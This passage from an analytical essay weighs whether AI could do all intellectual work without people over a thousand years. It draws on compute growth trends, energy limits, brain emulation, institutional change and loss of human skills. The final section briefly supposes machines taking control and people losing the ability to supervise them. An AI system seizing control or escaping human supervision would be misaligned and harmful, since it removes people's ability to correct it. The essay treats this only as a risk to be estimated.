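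Cotra asks about a case in which AI still depends on people for unskilled physical work but not for ideas. The workers wear head cameras, and an AI tells them what to do through earpieces. Lee thinks AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could replace the workers. He expects it to need tens of millions of people, whereas Cotra thinks it might need only thousands. In either case, AI's dependence on human workers would not keep people in intellectual work.

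Cotra and Lee would both watch how quickly robots improve and how many are made. Cotra would also like someone to map the whole AI supply chain and count the people it cannot run without. She guesses there are tens of millions today. Lee would pay most attention to humanoids, because he expects specialised machines to take over 95 to 99 per cent of the work in many jobs and leave the rest to a person.

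### How far a trend in compute can go

Surveys seldom look beyond about a century, so writers who want to go further often extend a trend. A simple example starts from the estimate Restrepo uses for all the world's computers, 10^21 operations per second. He adds a possible ceiling of 10^54, and in one calculation he widens the range for a human brain to 10^15–10^18.

Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. If total compute grew at that rate from 10^21, it would exceed that of eight billion human brains in 10 to 17 years and reach the ceiling in about 83 years.

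However, the starting figure dates from early 2023. According to Wiblin, the world's available compute has been tripling every year. Tripling for three and three-quarter years would bring the figure to about 6 × 10^22 by the end of 2026. The following table starts from there and illustrates how exponential growth works. It is not a forecast.

| Growth in compute | Years to overtake eight billion brains | Years to reach 10^54 |
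|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 5 to 13 | 78 |
| 20 per cent a year | 27 to 65 | about 390 |
| 5 per cent a year | 100 to 240 | about 1,470 |

The dates depend much more on the growth rate than on the starting figure. At 2.5-fold growth a year, a tenfold error in the starting figure changes each date by only two and a half years. There is no reason to expect the growth rate to stay the same for long.

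The fastest growth would have to stop well before the ceiling. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules. If each operation erased a single bit, 10^54 operations per second would need the output of more than seven million suns, and even light cannot reach that many stars in 78 years. Colder hardware, or designs that erase less information, would need less energy, but a civilisation would still have to spread over a huge volume of space.

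Compute growing steadily by more than about 7.5 per cent a year would reach the ceiling within a thousand years. Growth of 2.5-fold a year over the whole period would multiply compute by about 10^398, far beyond the ceiling. Compute trends may therefore help forecast the next decade or two, but they are almost no help for most of the millennium.

Having more computing power than eight billion brains wouldn't show that machines could do everything people can. A company with ten times as many computers as it needs may still lack the software to do a job. Good software may also need far less compute than a brain. The figures do suggest that a shortage of compute alone is unlikely to protect human work for centuries, especially since labour's share of income in Restrepo's model keeps falling as compute grows.

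### Cheaper machines

The most predictable long-run change is that machine work will need fewer resources. Wiblin reports that the price of a given amount of compute fell by around 30 per cent a year over the past decade. At that rate it would fall a thousandfold in 19 years. But the rent for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026, probably because AI was becoming useful faster than factories could make chips. That supports Smith's and Hendrickson's view that demand can keep compute valuable, at least for a while.

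Physical limits may eventually make energy the main cost. A person needs about 100 watts in food. On the same power, a machine running at room temperature and using the theoretical minimum energy per bit could erase about 3.5 × 10^22 bits per second. Even if each operation erased 100 bits, the machine could do the computation of nearly 350 brains, using Restrepo's highest estimate for a brain. Real machines may never reach this limit. But if hardware came close, an owner of energy who cared only about output would rather run machines than feed a person.

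The calculation supports the claim well if the claim means that human work isn't worth its cost. It doesn't show that people with their own land and energy would have to hand them over, or that a person who is already well fed has nothing useful to suggest.

### Changed people

People could also change over a thousand years, which is about 40 generations. Drugs, genetic selection or devices might make them more intelligent. Even if each generation did intellectual work twice as fast as its parents, which is very optimistic, their speed would grow by less than 3 per cent a year, and people would probably fall behind any machines that kept improving faster. If machines reached a limit, however, people could start to catch up.

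A more radical possibility is emulation, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy as software. Restrepo cites Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report *Whole Brain Emulation* for an estimate of the compute this might take. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and we don't know how much detail would be necessary. If it worked, an emulated engineer could run faster than a living one, make copies of itself, and exchange data directly with other software. The original argument about slow speech and typing would no longer apply.

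But emulation could make everyone who stays biological worse off by limiting what their skills could earn, because a firm could run a copy of the best engineer instead of hiring a living one. An H100 can perform about 10^15 simple operations per second. If that were enough to emulate a brain, running the copy would cost about as much as renting the chip, say $2 an hour. If a brain needed 10^18, the copy would need about 1,000 chips and cost $2,000 an hour, so it would undercut few living engineers until prices fell.

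An emulation would also compete with AI systems that don't imitate a brain. A firm that wanted only an engineer's skill with bridges would have no use for the engineer's childhood memories or sense of humour. After many rounds of editing for speed and efficiency, the emulation might have little in common with the original person.

The truth of the claim could therefore depend on whether emulations count as people. Landry's wider argument is about the survival of carbon-based life, so an emulation would not count. Someone who thinks a person is a set of memories, values and relationships might count it, at least before the editing. On that view, people could keep contributing for as long as emulations of them were worth running. Measuring output can't settle this disagreement, because both sides could agree on what the software did.

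### Changed institutions and lost skills

The time organisations need to adapt is one of the best reasons to expect human work to last for decades. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) argues that people will have to rebuild nearly every institution around AI. He expects this to take more than a year or two but less than the 40 years that electricity took, which is only 4 per cent of a millennium.

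Some of the work Cowen describes could last longer because it depends on what people want. He expects people to want new drugs tested on human beings even when they trust an AI simulation. He also expects them to debate for themselves which institutions have legitimate authority, even if AI systems could debate it better. Taking a drug in a trial is hardly intellectual labour. Debating the authority of institutions is intellectual labour that most citizens do without pay.

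Governments could also slow or limit AI. In a survey reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. If only one country banned machine work, it might fall behind its neighbours, so a lasting ban would probably need international enforcement.

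If people stop doing intellectual work, they may lose the ability to do it. Most experts don't expect this soon. In the Forecasting Research Institute panel, 73 per cent of experts thought AI would make Americans better at solving problems over the next 20 years, compared with 49 per cent of the public. But throughout those 20 years there will still be millions of people who learned their professions before AI could do them. After several generations without such people, Lee's example of the chip factories might apply to society as a whole, and nobody would know how to use the textbooks that remained.

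The claim that AI systems will do intellectual work without people could come true partly because people believed it. A society that stopped training scientists because machines were better would have no one left who could notice a machine's mistakes. This loss of expertise isn't inevitable, since professional Go players improved after machines overtook them, and people may go on studying mathematics for pleasure.

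### Whether a longer period makes the claim clearer

A long period makes one part of the claim more convincing. Cotra and Lee differ by about 40 years on self-sufficiency, and the answers to the two questions in the AI Impacts survey differ by nearly 70, but all these dates fall within the first century of a thousand-year period. Objections about clumsy robot hands, unreliable agents or missing training data become weaker with time, because engineers only have to solve each problem once. Anyone who thinks machines will never do all the work needs to identify an obstacle that centuries of research could not remove. Lee suggests that some abilities of the human body may depend on its biology, but he thinks sufficiently advanced AI would probably find a way around this.

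Other objections don't weaken in the same way. If a patient wants a human therapist or the law requires a human judge, a machine won't qualify, even after a thousand years of better chips and software. If people own land and power stations, they can go on working for one another, however little human help the machines require. Preferences, laws and ownership can all change, but engineering progress doesn't push them in any particular direction, except by making it more expensive to keep people in their jobs.

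A defender of the claim could still argue that it is more likely to hold over a longer period, because people might permanently lose their role at any point, for example if machines took control, and can never guarantee that they will keep it. If the chance of such a loss were 1 per cent a year, the chance that people would keep their role for a thousand years would be about 1 in 23,000.

This is probably the best argument from long periods, but it depends entirely on the yearly risk. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, people have a 37 per cent chance of keeping their role for a thousand years, and if it is 0.01 per cent, they have a 90 per cent chance. The risk could also fall over time if people used AI to build institutions much more stable than today's, or rise as people lost the skills to supervise machines. No one can estimate it to within a factor of a hundred, so people who disagree only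 slightly about the next decade can reach opposite conclusions about the next thousand years.
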